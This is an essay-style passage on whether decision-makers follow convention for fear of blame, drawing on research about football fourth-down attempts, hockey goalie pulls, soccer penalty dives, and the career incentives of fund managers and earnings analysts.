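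The same difficulty limits what can be learned from the risk preferences that Sandholtz and colleagues inferred for 2014 to 2022. They describe each preference as a quantile. If each option has ten equally likely results, ranked from worst to best, a coach at a low quantile might compare the third-worst result of each option and ignore how good the best results are. With 4 yards to go at the opponent's 38-yard line, punting looks best at low quantiles, kicking a field goal at middle ones and going for it at high ones.

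The method assumes that coaches knew the odds, so a coach who underestimated his offence would receive the same low quantile as one who feared blame. Coaches were more cautious in their own half, where a failure often gives the opponent an immediate chance to score. This fits a fear of visible failure, but also an ordinary wish to avoid bad outcomes. Coaches became less cautious over the period, which is relevant to a prediction Romer made.

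### The rise in attempts

Romer proposed to tell his two explanations apart by whether coaches' choices changed over time. If coaches kicked because they calculated badly, then experience, more data, faster computers and formal analysis would gradually move them towards the choices that win most often. Their behaviour would not change if they kicked because they disliked seeing the team's chances fall.

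Their behaviour has changed a great deal. The figures for 1994, 2004, 2014 and 2024 come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down More Than Ever* (2025), the 2019 figure from NBC Sports (2020), and the 2025 figure from Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. The last column adjusts for changes in the number of teams and games.

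| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Attempts per team per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 1.0 |
| 2004 | 456 | 0.9 |
| 2014 | 451 | 0.9 |
| 2019 | 609 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 766 | 1.4 |
| 2025, with one week left | 837 | 1.6 |

*Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*, by the football data company PFF, gives higher numbers. It reports a record average of 30.75 attempts per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. That makes 984 attempts in 2025, whereas the count of 837 with a week left implies a final total of about 890. PFF probably uses a broader definition, perhaps including playoff games or plays cancelled by penalties. The difference hardly affects the trend. Teams played 17 games in 2025 and 16 a decade earlier, so PFF's figures imply a rise of 73% per game, while the totals in the table imply a rise of about 85% between 2014 and 2025.

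Some of the recent increase in fourth-down attempts comes from changes to the kicking rules. A new kickoff rule in 2024, adjusted in 2025, moved the average starting position after a kickoff forward by more than 5 yards. Teams therefore reach fourth down closer to the opponent's goal line, where going for it is more attractive. Another change lets teams prepare the balls used for kicking in advance, which adds a few yards to each kicker's range. A team that can now try a 58-yard field goal has less need to punt, but also less need to go for it. The record low number of punts in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that coaches have become bolder.

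Fourth and 1 allows a cleaner comparison because the recorded distance is always the same. Teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The rate had already reached 69% early in the 2020 season, up from less than half in 2017, according to NBC Sports. Nearly all of the increase on these plays therefore came before the new kickoff rule.

Better offences explain part of the rise in fourth-down attempts. The success rate on fourth and 1 rose from 65% to 71% between 2014 and 2024, which made going for it a somewhat better choice. But by Romer's estimates, most of these attempts were already the better choice at the lower rate, and coaches' willingness to try rose much more than the success rate. Michael Roach told MTSU News (2020) that college coaches were becoming a little more aggressive but were still generally too conservative.

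The boldest coaches have continued to go for it on fourth down in 2026. In late October, Smith's *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more than Dan Campbell* (2026) described a surprising attempt by Campbell at his own 24-yard line late in a game. Two weeks later, Smith's *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (2026) ranked the coaches of Detroit and New England first and second. These reports concern individual coaches, so they do not show whether the league as a whole has become bolder again. A new record would also be hard to interpret. Alper's *2026 season has seen the most kickoff return yards ever through two weeks* (2026) shows that the kickoff rule was still producing long returns in September. Missed kicks had reached a five-year high by late October, according to Carvalho's *NFL kickers struggling in 2026* (2026), which would give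 coaches another reason to go for it instead of kicking.

### When the conventional choice changes

By Romer's test, the increase suggests that coaches had been miscalculating rather than acting on a fixed dislike of falling behind. But he designed the test to separate those two explanations, and fear of blame also predicts a change if observers start to blame coaches for different things.

Analytics gave coaches better estimates, and gave owners, journalists and fans the same ones. A coach who fails on fourth and 1 can now point to published estimates in favor of the attempt, and to other coaches who would have done the same. An attempt that would have been bold in 2005 may now be conventional. Coaches could therefore fear blame as much as ever and still go for it much more often.

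Coaches and the public learned about the models over much the same years, so football cannot clearly show whether coaches were waiting for observers to see the figures. The timing does count slightly against miscalculation as the explanation. Romer's argument was available by 2002, but attempts were no more common in 2014. They then rose by about a third in five years. Fox Sports dates the change to 2017, when an aggressive Philadelphia team won the Super Bowl. If coaches feared blame, they might well have followed convention until a prominent success made it safe to break. But the same success could have persuaded coaches who had been unconvinced by an economics paper, and many may have had no one to give them a recommendation during a game.

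Sports Info Solutions' *The Best 4th Down Decision Maker is Still in Detroit* calls the NFL a "copycat" league and says other coaches are now imitating Campbell. They could be copying him to win or to avoid standing out.

Commentary from the January 2026 playoffs suggests that coaches may now have to justify kicking as well as going for it. When Pittsburgh kicked a field goal on fourth and 3, the television analyst Troy Aikman noted that many teams would have gone for it, then defended the kick. Johnson had to explain himself to a reporter during a game in which two of Chicago's failed fourth-down attempts had led to Green Bay touchdowns, though Chicago came back to win. Newsday quotes him as saying that he would never apologise for being "a little unorthodox", which suggests that he did not yet see his approach as conventional.

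If convention comes to favour going for it, fear of blame should make some coaches attempt too many fourth downs. This follows from Romer's point that herding can push coaches in either direction. PFF thinks the Chicago and Arizona coaches may already have gone for it too often. Between 2021 and 2025, each team made at least 162 attempts and ranked in the bottom five for both success rate and the share of decisions that agreed with PFF's model. Seattle made the fewest attempts in the league and had the second-highest agreement rate. However, agreement rates ranged only from 72% to 81%, and many fourth downs are too close for any model to identify the better choice, so the lowest-ranked teams may have been unlucky in which close decisions they faced.

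## Goalkeeper decisions in ice hockey and soccer

Ice hockey coaches face a choice much like the fourth-down decision in American football. A team normally has six players on the ice, including the goalkeeper, or goalie. If it is losing near the end of a game, the coach can "pull the goalie", replacing him with an extra attacker and leaving the net empty. This makes both teams more likely to score. The Boston Bruins tried it in a 1931 playoff game when they trailed by one goal with a minute left. They didn't score, and they lost the game. Other teams still took up the tactic, and for decades they also waited until about the last minute to use it.

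### When to pull the goalie

In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season to calculate the best time to pull the goalkeeper.

| Chance of a goal in any ten seconds | Trailing team | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Both goalies on the ice | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Trailing team's net empty | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Pulling the goalie triples the trailing team's chance of scoring but multiplies the opponent's by more than six, so it worsens the team's average goal difference. But the league ranks teams by points, awarding two for a win, one for a loss in overtime and none for a loss in normal time. A draw at the end of normal time is therefore worth about 1.5 points, while losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

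The model starts at the end of the game and works backwards. With ten seconds left, a team one goal down can only hope to draw level. If it keeps its goalie, it can expect 0.0065 × 1.5 = 0.010 points, and if it pulls him, 0.0197 × 1.5 = 0.030. With twenty seconds left, the next ten seconds will lead to one of three situations whose values the model has already worked out:

value of pulling = (0.9373 × value when one goal down) + (0.0197 × value when level) + (0.0430 × value when two goals down)

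This comes to about (0.9373 × 0.030) + (0.0197 × 1.49) + 0 = 0.057 points, compared with 0.039 for waiting another ten seconds. Asness and Brown repeat the calculation for each earlier moment, assuming the coach will make the best choice from then on.

Conceding matters more earlier in the game, because a team one goal down still has time to equalise without pulling its goalie. Under the model, a coach should pull the goalie once the gain from an equaliser is about 2.8 times the loss from conceding. A team one goal down reaches that point with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. A team two goals down should pull its goalie with 13 minutes left and, if it then scores, put him back until 6:10 remains. The figures of 5:40 and 11:40, which also circulate, come from Asness and Brown's first draft, in which Michael Lopez found an error in the scoring rates.

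Asness and Brown estimate that the best policy for pulling the goalie is worth 0.05 standings points a game more than never pulling him, or about 4 points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, four more points could have put either of two teams into the playoffs. But every NHL team already pulled its goalie sometimes. At the paper's scoring rates, a team one goal down with 6:10 left will tie the game at some point about 19% of the time if it never pulls the goalie, 25% if it waits until the last 90 seconds, and 32% if it pulls him immediately. Coaches who followed the usual practice were therefore already getting about half of the benefit.

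### Doubts about the exact time

Earlier researchers had also concluded that coaches waited too long, but most recommended a smaller change. Donald Morrison and Rita Wheat, using data from the higher-scoring 1978–79 season, suggested pulling the goalie with 2:00 to 2:30 left. David Beaudoin and Tim Swartz simulated whole games and suggested about 3:00 for a visiting team when both sides are at full strength. They allowed for the chance that a coach who waits will get a power play, when the opponent is a player short because of a penalty.

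The scoring rate with an empty net may also make early pulling look better than it is. The rate comes from 2,206 minutes of play, most of it presumably very late in games, when coaches could use their best attackers and choose a promising moment. It implies a 21.2% chance of scoring in two minutes, but teams scored on only 18.7% of actual power plays that season. Dave Hakstol, then coach of the Seattle Kraken, told The Spokesman-Review in *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) that players stay on the ice for about a minute at a time, so a coach who pulls the goalie with three or four minutes left will soon have to rely on a weaker group.

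These doubts affect the size of the mistake more than its direction. If the trailing team's scoring rate with an empty net were a quarter lower, the best time to pull the goalkeeper would still be about four minutes before the end. The rate would have to be 60% lower to justify waiting until the last minute.

The decision to pull the goalie also depends on where the puck is. In *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, Zaman and Tan assume that a team cannot concede in the next ten seconds if the puck is at the opponent's end, and cannot score if the puck is at its own end. They also assume that a coach who wants his goalie back must wait one minute for play to stop.

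| Position of the puck | Time left when the coach should pull the goalie, one goal down | Two goals down |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's end | 9:10 | 19:40 |
| Middle of the rink | 5:30 | 12:40 |
| Own end | 0:10 | 0:20 |

A coach who still has his goalie on the ice with four minutes left may therefore be sensibly waiting for the puck to leave his own end. But the exact times are sensitive to the assumptions. If the goalie could return after 20 seconds instead of a minute, the time to pull him when the puck is at the opponent's end would move from 9:10 to 15:00 left. Under Zaman's own 2001 model, a team should pull the goalie with 5:09 left even when the puck is at its own end.

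### Why coaches wait

Asness and Brown think coaches understand hockey well enough but have the wrong incentives. Teams reward them for seeming to be good coaches, which is not quite the same as winning, and observers notice harmful actions more than harmful inaction. A coach who pulls his goalie with ten minutes left while trailing 2–0, and then loses 5–0, will be widely criticised. One who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say that his players worked hard and were unlucky. Brown told Newswise that coaches are often "content to lose quietly and gracefully".

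The paper supports this explanation only with plausible examples. It has no data on how journalists or team owners react when a coach pulls the goalkeeper early, or on whether coaches who do so lose their jobs. It also mentions other explanations. Coaches may dislike "locking in" a defeat, as investors dislike selling shares at a loss. Or the league may benefit from close finishes, in which case late pulls could be good for business even if teams lose some points as a result.

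The scoring rates show why fear of blame would be a particularly strong deterrent here. A team that pulls its goalie with 6:10 left will concede before it equalises 62% of the time. If it is still one goal down with 1:30 left and pulls him then, it will concede first 30% of the time. The best choice in hockey therefore usually leads to a goal against, whereas the choice Romer recommended on fourth and 1 usually succeeded. Someone who judged each decision by its result would think most early pulls were mistakes.

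But the coach himself might draw the same conclusion and stop for that reason. Seattle pulled its goalie early nine times during a poor start to the 2021–22 season and conceded seven goals. Hakstol told the newspaper that early pulls with the team two goals down "were not successful with the group this year". Nine attempts are too few to test a tactic that should usually fail, so he may have read too much into bad luck. He may also have been right about his own team. Over the season, Seattle scored 5 goals with its net empty and conceded 26, while Minnesota, with the same number of opportunities, scored 18 and conceded 18.

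Ordinary risk aversion is a weaker explanation, because pulling the goalie at the right time makes defeat less likely. For it to apply, a coach would have to mind the margin of a defeat as well as the defeat itself. It is harder to rule out that some coaches simply don't believe the tactic works. When the Soviet Union lost 4–3 to a team of American college players at the 1980 Olympics, its coach, Viktor Tikhonov, never pulled his goalie. One of his players later said that they had not even practised with an extra attacker, because Tikhonov didn't believe in it.

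Zaman and Tan suggest that coaches need "air cover", a justification that fans will accept, such as a restart at the opponent's end. This is also untested, but researchers could check whether coaches pull the goalie much more readily after such a restart than the improvement in the odds warrants. A study like Owens and Roach's, comparing the timing of pulls with each coach's risk of dismissal, would test career concerns more directly.

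### Earlier pulls in the NHL

Coaches traditionally pulled the goalie with about 70 seconds left when one goal down and about 100 seconds left when further behind, according to the Canadian sports network TSN (2018). TSN dates the first big change to the 2014–15 season, around the time research on the question began to reach the public. The analyst Meghan Hall, cited in The Spokesman-Review, found that the average time left when the goalie was pulled rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:46 in 2019–20, then fell to 1:37 in the part of the following season she covered.

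Teams that pulled the goalie when one goal down also equalised more often, 13.5% of the time in 2013–14 and 18.1% in early 2021. Given Asness and Brown's scoring rates, pulling the goalie with 1:37 left instead of 1:13 should raise the success rate from about 12% to 15%, so earlier timing could explain more than half the improvement. Better attacking or better-chosen moments may account for the rest.

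Colorado's coach, Jared Bednar, said in 2022 that many coaches had become comfortable with pulling the goalie with three minutes left. He gave much of the credit to his predecessor, Patrick Roy, who was one of the first to do it early. Roy had been a legendary goalie, so his reputation could survive a few goals into an empty net, much as Belichick's championships protected him in football. But Roy might also have understood the decision better than other coaches because he had been a goalie.

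The trend seems to have continued. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* reports that over the past decade coaches have pulled goalies earlier and more successfully, with more goals for both teams. theScore's *New contenders?* reports that 139 of the first 177 games of the 2025–26 season ended with a one-goal margin, or a larger margin that included an empty-net goal, the highest share on record at that stage of a season. This is only indirect evidence about coaches, because more close games would give them more reason to pull the goalie even if their habits hadn't changed.

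As with the growth of fourth-down attempts, coaches may have been learning the odds or following a change in what critics would accept. The small steps fit reputational herding quite well, since a coach who pulls his goalie with 2:00 left when others do it at 1:30 stands out far less than one who does it at 6:00. But a coach who only half believed the models would also pull his goalie only slightly earlier.

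### Goalkeepers who dive

In American football and hockey, the conventional choice also looks like the cautious one, so it is hard to tell conformity from caution. Penalty kicks in soccer separate the two. A player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper to beat, and the ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The keeper must choose to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre before he can see where the ball is going. Nearly all keepers dive, so the conventional choice is to act rather than stand still.

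Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) collected 311 penalties from top leagues and championships for *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*. Three judges recorded where each ball went and what the keeper did. The researchers excluded 18 shots that missed the goal and 7 on which the judges disagreed too much, leaving 286.

| Goalkeeper's choice | Kicks | Saves | Save rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dived left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
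| Stayed in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Dived right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |

Keepers dived for 93.7% of penalties, although those who stayed in the centre saved shots at more than twice the rate. Bar-Eli and colleagues propose an "action bias" based on norm theory. Because diving is normal, a keeper who dives the wrong way can feel that he did his best, while one who stands still and concedes seems to have done nothing. A preference for doing nothing cannot explain the diving, and neither can ordinary risk aversion, since a penalty on target has only two results that matter, a goal or a save.

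The advantage of staying is probably much smaller than the table suggests. It is based on six saves, and 10 of the 18 kicks faced by keepers who stayed (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% in the whole sample. These keepers may have read the kicker's movements, or just been lucky. If they had faced the usual mix of shots and still saved 60% of the central ones, they would have saved about 17% overall. On the same basis, keepers would have saved 12% when diving left and 11% when diving right. A gain of 5 percentage points would still be valuable, but it is a quarter of the apparent gain.

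To test their explanation, the researchers surveyed 32 leading goalkeepers in Israel, and 25 considered diving more normal than staying in the centre. The keepers also rated from 1 to 10 how bad they would feel if they conceded after each choice. Seventeen gave every choice the same rating, which for 15 of them was 10. Among the rest, 11 would feel worse after staying and 4 after diving, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

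The survey covered only the keepers' own feelings. Nobody asked coaches, teammates or fans whether they would think less of a keeper who stood still. A keeper could dread regretting that choice even if nobody were watching, so even a clearer result would not have distinguished private regret from concern for reputation.

### When kickers respond

If keepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would soon shoot only into the corners. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that staying was best given how kickers behaved at the time. Critics replied that the kickers' behaviour cannot be taken as fixed. A keeper's best choice is part of a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player varies his choices so that the other cannot gain by favouring one direction.

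In *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* (2009), Azar and Bar-Eli, two of the original researchers, calculated that equilibrium from the same 286 kicks. They first worked out how often each kind of shot beats each kind of dive. They then found the mixture of dives that would make a kicker equally likely to score in any direction, and the mixture of kicks that would make a keeper equally likely to make a save whatever he did.

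| Choice | Actual | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper stays in the centre | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Kicker shoots at the centre | 28.7% | 20.3% |

At the equilibrium, a keeper would save about 12% of shots by staying or by diving either way. Standing still would therefore lose its whole advantage if the share of central shots fell from 29% to 20%. The keepers' apparent mistake also shrinks, because they should have stayed for about 31 of the 286 kicks rather than all of them, and they actually stayed for 18. Azar and Bar-Eli conclude that equilibrium predicts the players' choices better than any of the alternatives they tried, and that the action bias may be small.

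*Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose, 2002) had already found that penalties in the French and Italian leagues fitted several predictions of equilibrium play. But keepers in that sample stayed in the centre only about 2% of the time, so, as Bar-Eli and colleagues point out, the result depends almost entirely on choices between left and right. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's 2003 study also supports equilibrium play, but its main analysis allowed only those two directions. *Game Plan* (2020) used a much larger sample of 12,399 kicks, but it too began with a two-option game, with the kicker's natural side as one option and the other side as the second. Larger samples analysed this way cannot show whether keepers neglect the centre.

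*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) is the reply that directly addresses the centre. It re-examined the earlier data and added 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga. It found that, when the middle is treated as a strategic option, keepers' choices were on average very close to the best available. On this view, diving is a good rule of thumb and needs no special explanation.

Averages can mislead in either direction because players differ. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* studied kickers and keepers who had faced each other repeatedly and found that most behaved as the theory predicts. Treating different opponents as identical had made some players wrongly appear irrational. *Stop Guessing* (2025) compares model goalkeepers and finds that the best policy depends on how far each can dive and how well he reads the kicker's movements. A keeper who can wait before committing has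 options that are not captured by recording only whether he went left, went right or stayed in the centre.

### Mistaken beliefs and embarrassed kickers

Azar and Bar-Eli also asked 21 leading Israeli goalkeepers where penalties go. On average, the keepers thought only about 10% went to the centre, about a third of the actual share in the sample. If they were right, staying would save about 6% of shots and diving about 13%, so a keeper with those beliefs should dive even if he has no fear of regret or ridicule. Miscalculation could therefore explain the whole pattern. The comparison is imperfect, because half the answers were about an imaginary expert kicker and the rest about an Israeli league, while the actual kicks came from several countries.

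Kickers may also have a reputation to protect. In *Think Like a Freak* (2014), Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner report that only 17% of penalties go down the middle, although those shots are seven percentage points more likely to score. They suggest that kickers fear looking foolish if the keeper stands still and catches the ball. The kickers in Bar-Eli and colleagues' sample seemed less reluctant, since they aimed at the centre more often than they would in equilibrium. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because in that sample the centre was the whole middle third of the goal and shots that missed were left out.

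These motives are hard to trace because, in equilibrium, each player's fear should change the other's behavior. A kicker who especially dreads having a central shot saved will shoot there only if keepers rarely stay in the center, so his fear should lead keepers to dive more. Likewise, a keeper who dreads conceding while standing still will stay only if central shots are common, so his fear should lead kickers to aim there more often. Both departures in the table above are in the direction these fears would produce. The fears need not be strong. At the actual mixture of shots, a keeper would be willing to dive if he minded a goal conceded while standing still only about 6% more than any other goal.

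A small reputational effect is therefore quite possible but also very hard to detect in 286 kicks, and the keepers' mistaken beliefs would produce much the same figures. A better test would give keepers accurate statistics on each kicker and compare their choices in private training with their choices in matches. If they stayed in the centre more often in training, against kickers who shot as they do in matches, concern about what spectators think would be a much more convincing explanation.

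## Stock analysts and fund managers

Owens and Roach showed that football coaches in danger of dismissal choose more cautiously, but they could not show that bold choices got coaches fired. In finance, researchers can look for both effects in the same records. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) chose to study mutual funds because many managers do similar jobs, their returns and departures are on record, and their holdings show how unusual each portfolio is.

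Stock analysts leave an even clearer record. They work for brokerages and publish forecasts of companies' earnings, which anyone can compare with the consensus (the average of other analysts' forecasts) and later with the actual figure. Identifying the conventional choice is a matter of judgement in most fields, but here it is the consensus, so each analyst's distance from it can be measured.

### Which fund managers lose their jobs

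Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who had sole charge of a US share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if, by the start of the next year, the manager had left the fund and was running less money or no fund at all. Dismissals made up 204 of 1,320 cases, or 15.5%. Some of these managers may have left by choice, but the 98 who disappeared from the industry had the worst returns of any group that left, and only four of them were over 60.

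Performance here means each fund's return above or below what its exposure to the stock market would predict. A 44-year-old manager, the average age, who did ten percentage points worse than average was about 7 points more likely to be dismissed. For a 34-year-old, the increase was 14 points. Employers have seen less of a young manager's record, so one bad year should change their opinion more. Older managers may also have become harder to remove.

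Among managers under 45, poor returns increased the risk of dismissal much more than good returns reduced it. Each point below the market's return added 1.72 percentage points to the risk, while each point above it removed only 0.32. If a young manager who would otherwise match the market makes a bet that will gain or lose 5 points, losing adds 8.6 percentage points to the risk of dismissal and winning removes 1.6. With L at 1.72 and G at 0.32, the threshold L/(G + L) is 84%, so the manager needs at least that chance of winning for the bet not to raise the expected risk of dismissal, although the fund would break even at 50%. For managers aged 45 and over, the effects of poor and good returns did not differ significantly in size.

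This would discourage risky bets of any kind, including popular ones. To find out whether employers also penalised unconventional bets, Chevalier and Ellison compared managers with similar returns but different portfolios. They measured how far each fund differed from the average fund of its type in its mix of industries, its exposure to the market as a whole, and its unsystematic risk (the swings in its returns that the market does not explain). The table shows how many percentage points a fairly unusual portfolio (one standard deviation further from the norm) added to the risk of dismissal.

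| Manager | Unusual mix of industries | Unusual level of unsystematic risk | Unusual exposure to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, below the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, above the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, below the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, above the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only three of these figures are statistically significant, all for managers who had done badly: the first two in the top row, and the 2.7 for 45-year-olds with an unusual mix of industries. If two managers trailed the market by the same amount, the one with the more unusual portfolio would therefore be more likely to lose the job than the one who had invested like other managers.

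Keynes's remark goes further by ranking conventional failure above unconventional success. The figures do not support that ranking, even if employers gave less credit for unconventional success. A young manager with an ordinary portfolio who trailed the market by 5 points was about 8.6 points more likely to be dismissed than one who matched it. One who beat the market by 5 points with an unusual mix of industries was only about 0.4 points more likely to be dismissed (2.0 − 1.6) than the manager who matched it.

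The prospect of promotion, however, gives managers a reason to take risks. An unusual mix of industries raised a successful 35-year-old's chance of moving to a larger fund by 1.9 percentage points, a large increase given that only 2.8% of managers made such a move in a typical year. But if a young manager has an even chance of beating the market, the unusual mix adds an average of about 3.3 points to the risk of dismissal and only 0.9 to the chance of promotion. The manager would have to care more than three times as much about promotion as about dismissal to find the unusual mix attractive on career grounds alone.

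### From younger managers' portfolios to career concerns

Younger managers held more conventional portfolios, as we would expect if they were responding to these incentives. The portfolio of a manager ten years younger than average was 11% closer to the typical fund's mix of industries, 12% closer to its level of unsystematic risk and 11% closer to its market exposure. Younger managers also took about 7% less unsystematic risk.

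The case for career concerns is that employers punish young managers more heavily than older ones for holding unusual portfolios, and young managers hold fewer of them. Dismissals do not obviously explain this pattern. If bold managers lose their jobs more often, the older managers who remain should be more conventional than the younger ones, but Chevalier and Ellison found the reverse.

Several other explanations do fit. An inexperienced manager may have less reliable information and be right to invest like other managers. Fund companies may also give younger managers less freedom, in which case the managers are following instructions. A company that sells a "growth" fund has promised customers a certain style of investing, so it may punish a manager who departs from that style, whatever it thinks of the manager's ability.

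Jeff Vinik's time running Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund shows how hard these motives are to separate. In 1995 the press criticised him for holding so many technology shares, although the fund beat 80% of growth funds that year. In 1996 he moved heavily into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six points and left. Chevalier and Ellison quote the *New York Times*'s conclusion that his trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it". Customers who had bought a share fund and ended up holding bonds had a fair complaint, regardless of his ability.

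Fund companies may also dismiss managers for poor returns in order to keep customers. Investors withdraw money after a bad year, and Chevalier and Ellison estimate that replacing the manager may cut the outflow by about half, though the evidence for this is weaker. In that case, a young manager would have the same reason to be careful even if the employer privately blamed the bad year on luck.

The young managers' caution may also have cost investors nothing. Investors can spread their money over many funds, so they gain from a manager's unusual bets only if those bets earn more on average. Chevalier and Ellison did not show that the younger managers passed up such bets, and in separate work they found weak evidence that younger managers had better returns than older ones. Their study therefore supports the claims about punishment and behaviour much better than the claim about lost value.

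### Analysts who forecast alone

An analyst's forecast is a single public number, unlike a fund manager's portfolio, which mixes hundreds of decisions. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) asked whether brokerages punish analysts for boldness itself. They had to hold accuracy constant, because analysts whose bold forecasts turned out wrong would lose their jobs anyway.

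Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share. One analyst forecasts $1.00, another forecasts $1.20, and the company earns $1.10. Both analysts are off by 10 cents, but only the second departed from the consensus. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, for forecasts that departed from the consensus.

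Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, published later and revised their forecasts more often. Publishing later makes it easier to see other analysts' forecasts first, but it also gives beginners more time to work out their own.

Analysts who appear to be penalized for bold forecasts may partly be penalized for pessimistic ones. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that, at equal accuracy, analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when the analyst's own firm had helped the company sell its shares. An analyst who forecasts $1.20 when others forecast $1.00 may please an employer who would resent a forecast of 80 cents, although both are equally far from the consensus. A brokerage with shares to sell has a commercial reason to prefer optimism,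 whereas the penalty in Scharfstein and Stein's model comes from doubts about ability.

Two further findings complicate the view that inexperienced analysts are timid. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after changing employers. The paper suggests that they may just be unfamiliar with the new workplace, though herding would also make sense if they wanted to avoid a conspicuous mistake in front of a new boss. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang used data from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind in the competition for awards and pay became bolder than those who were ahead. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. Inexperienced analysts, who have the most reason to herd, therefore also seem quickest to stop when herding would mean losing, much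 like the failing manager who takes big risks in the hope of recovering.

### Shared information and exaggerated forecasts

Forecasts close to the consensus, treated above as a sign of conformity, may also occur because analysts, like investors, read the same reports or sensibly learn from one another. If an analyst estimates earnings of $1.50 from their own research and the forecasts of twenty competent rivals average $1.00, the best estimate might be $1.10. Publishing that figure would then be good forecasting, even though it looks timid compared with the analyst's own research.

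Researchers need to know whether analysts publish their best estimates or shade them toward the consensus. They cannot see the best estimates, but they can see the forecast errors. An honest forecast should turn out too high about as often as too low. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of earnings is $1.10 and the consensus is lower. If the analyst publishes $1.05 to stay near the consensus, actual earnings will be above the forecast more than half the time. If the analyst exaggerates the difference and publishes $1.20, earnings will be below the forecast more than half the time.

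Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) built a test on this idea in *Who herds?*. The test averages how often forecasts above the consensus prove too high and how often forecasts below it prove too low. An average under 50% indicates herding, and one over 50% indicates anti-herding. Shared information does not bias the test, since it moves the consensus and the honest forecast together. An unexpected boom across an industry does not bias it either. If a boom leaves 70% of all forecasts too low, those above the consensus prove too high 30% of the time and those below it prove too low 70% of the time, so the average is still 50%.

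Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts systematically overshot the consensus by a large amount in the direction of their own information, rather than herding. They overshot less when they had more information. The economist Eric Zitzewitz, using a different method, estimated that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. At that rate, an analyst whose best estimate was 10 cents above the consensus would publish a forecast 24 cents above it.

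Other researchers have repeated the test elsewhere. *Do German Security Analysts Herd?* reports anti-herding among German analysts, and Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found it in forecasts of house building. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding made the housing forecasts less accurate, so boldness reduced their value.

The exaggeration fits Prendergast and Stole's model, in which people overstate what they know in order to look well informed. It could also come from overconfidence, which doesn't depend on wanting to impress anyone, or from the commissions a brokerage earns when a striking forecast leads clients to trade.

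Careful studies disagree on whether analysts have an incentive to herd. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerages, which reduce the number of analysts following a company for reasons unrelated to its prospects. The paper's theory predicts that with fewer analysts, forecasts will spread out if analysts want to be near one another and draw together if they want to stand apart. The paper reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd. Cohn and Juergens (2014) separated analysts' influence on one another from news that reaches them all. When a rival published a forecast 10 cents higher than an analyst's own, the analyst raised their forecast by about 2 to 4 cents. That is roughly what might happen if analysts were learning sensibly from one another, and they found no support for either herding or anti-herding driven by career concerns.

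The anti-herding results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Bernhardt and colleagues compared analysts with an honest forecaster, while Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones. Suppose experienced analysts publish forecasts three times as far from the consensus as their true estimates, and inexperienced analysts publish forecasts 1.5 times as far. Inexperienced analysts would deviate less, as Hong and colleagues found, even though the profession as a whole exaggerated. Fear of dismissal would then be making their forecasts more honest. Their caution hides information from clients only if their forecasts are closer to the consensus than their true estimates are. Running Bernhardt's test on inexperienced analysts alone would show whether they are.

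Owen Lamont's research on economic forecasters, published in 2002, can be read in the same two ways. In an earlier version covering 1971 to 1989, as summarised by Chevalier and Ellison, Lamont found that forecasters moved further from the consensus as they grew older. Younger forecasters may have been afraid to stand out. But Lamont also suggested that forecasters may seek shock value or marketability, and a startling prediction may be more useful to an established forecaster.

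### What happens after an award

Veterans differ from beginners in age, skill and experience as well as reputation, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. Winning an award comes closer to changing reputation alone. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (*Strategy Science*, December 2025), Liyue Yan compared analysts who won a performance award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the result. The change among runners-up shows how the winners would have changed without the award. If, to use invented figures, winners went from following the crowd 50% of the time to 40%, and runners-up from 50% to 48%, the effect of the award would be a fall of 8 percentage points.

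Winners herded less after the award than expected from the comparison with runners-up. In *Consequences of Winning*, the dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, Yan describes the motive for herding as a wish to avoid being "uniquely wrong", even if that meant being wrong more often.

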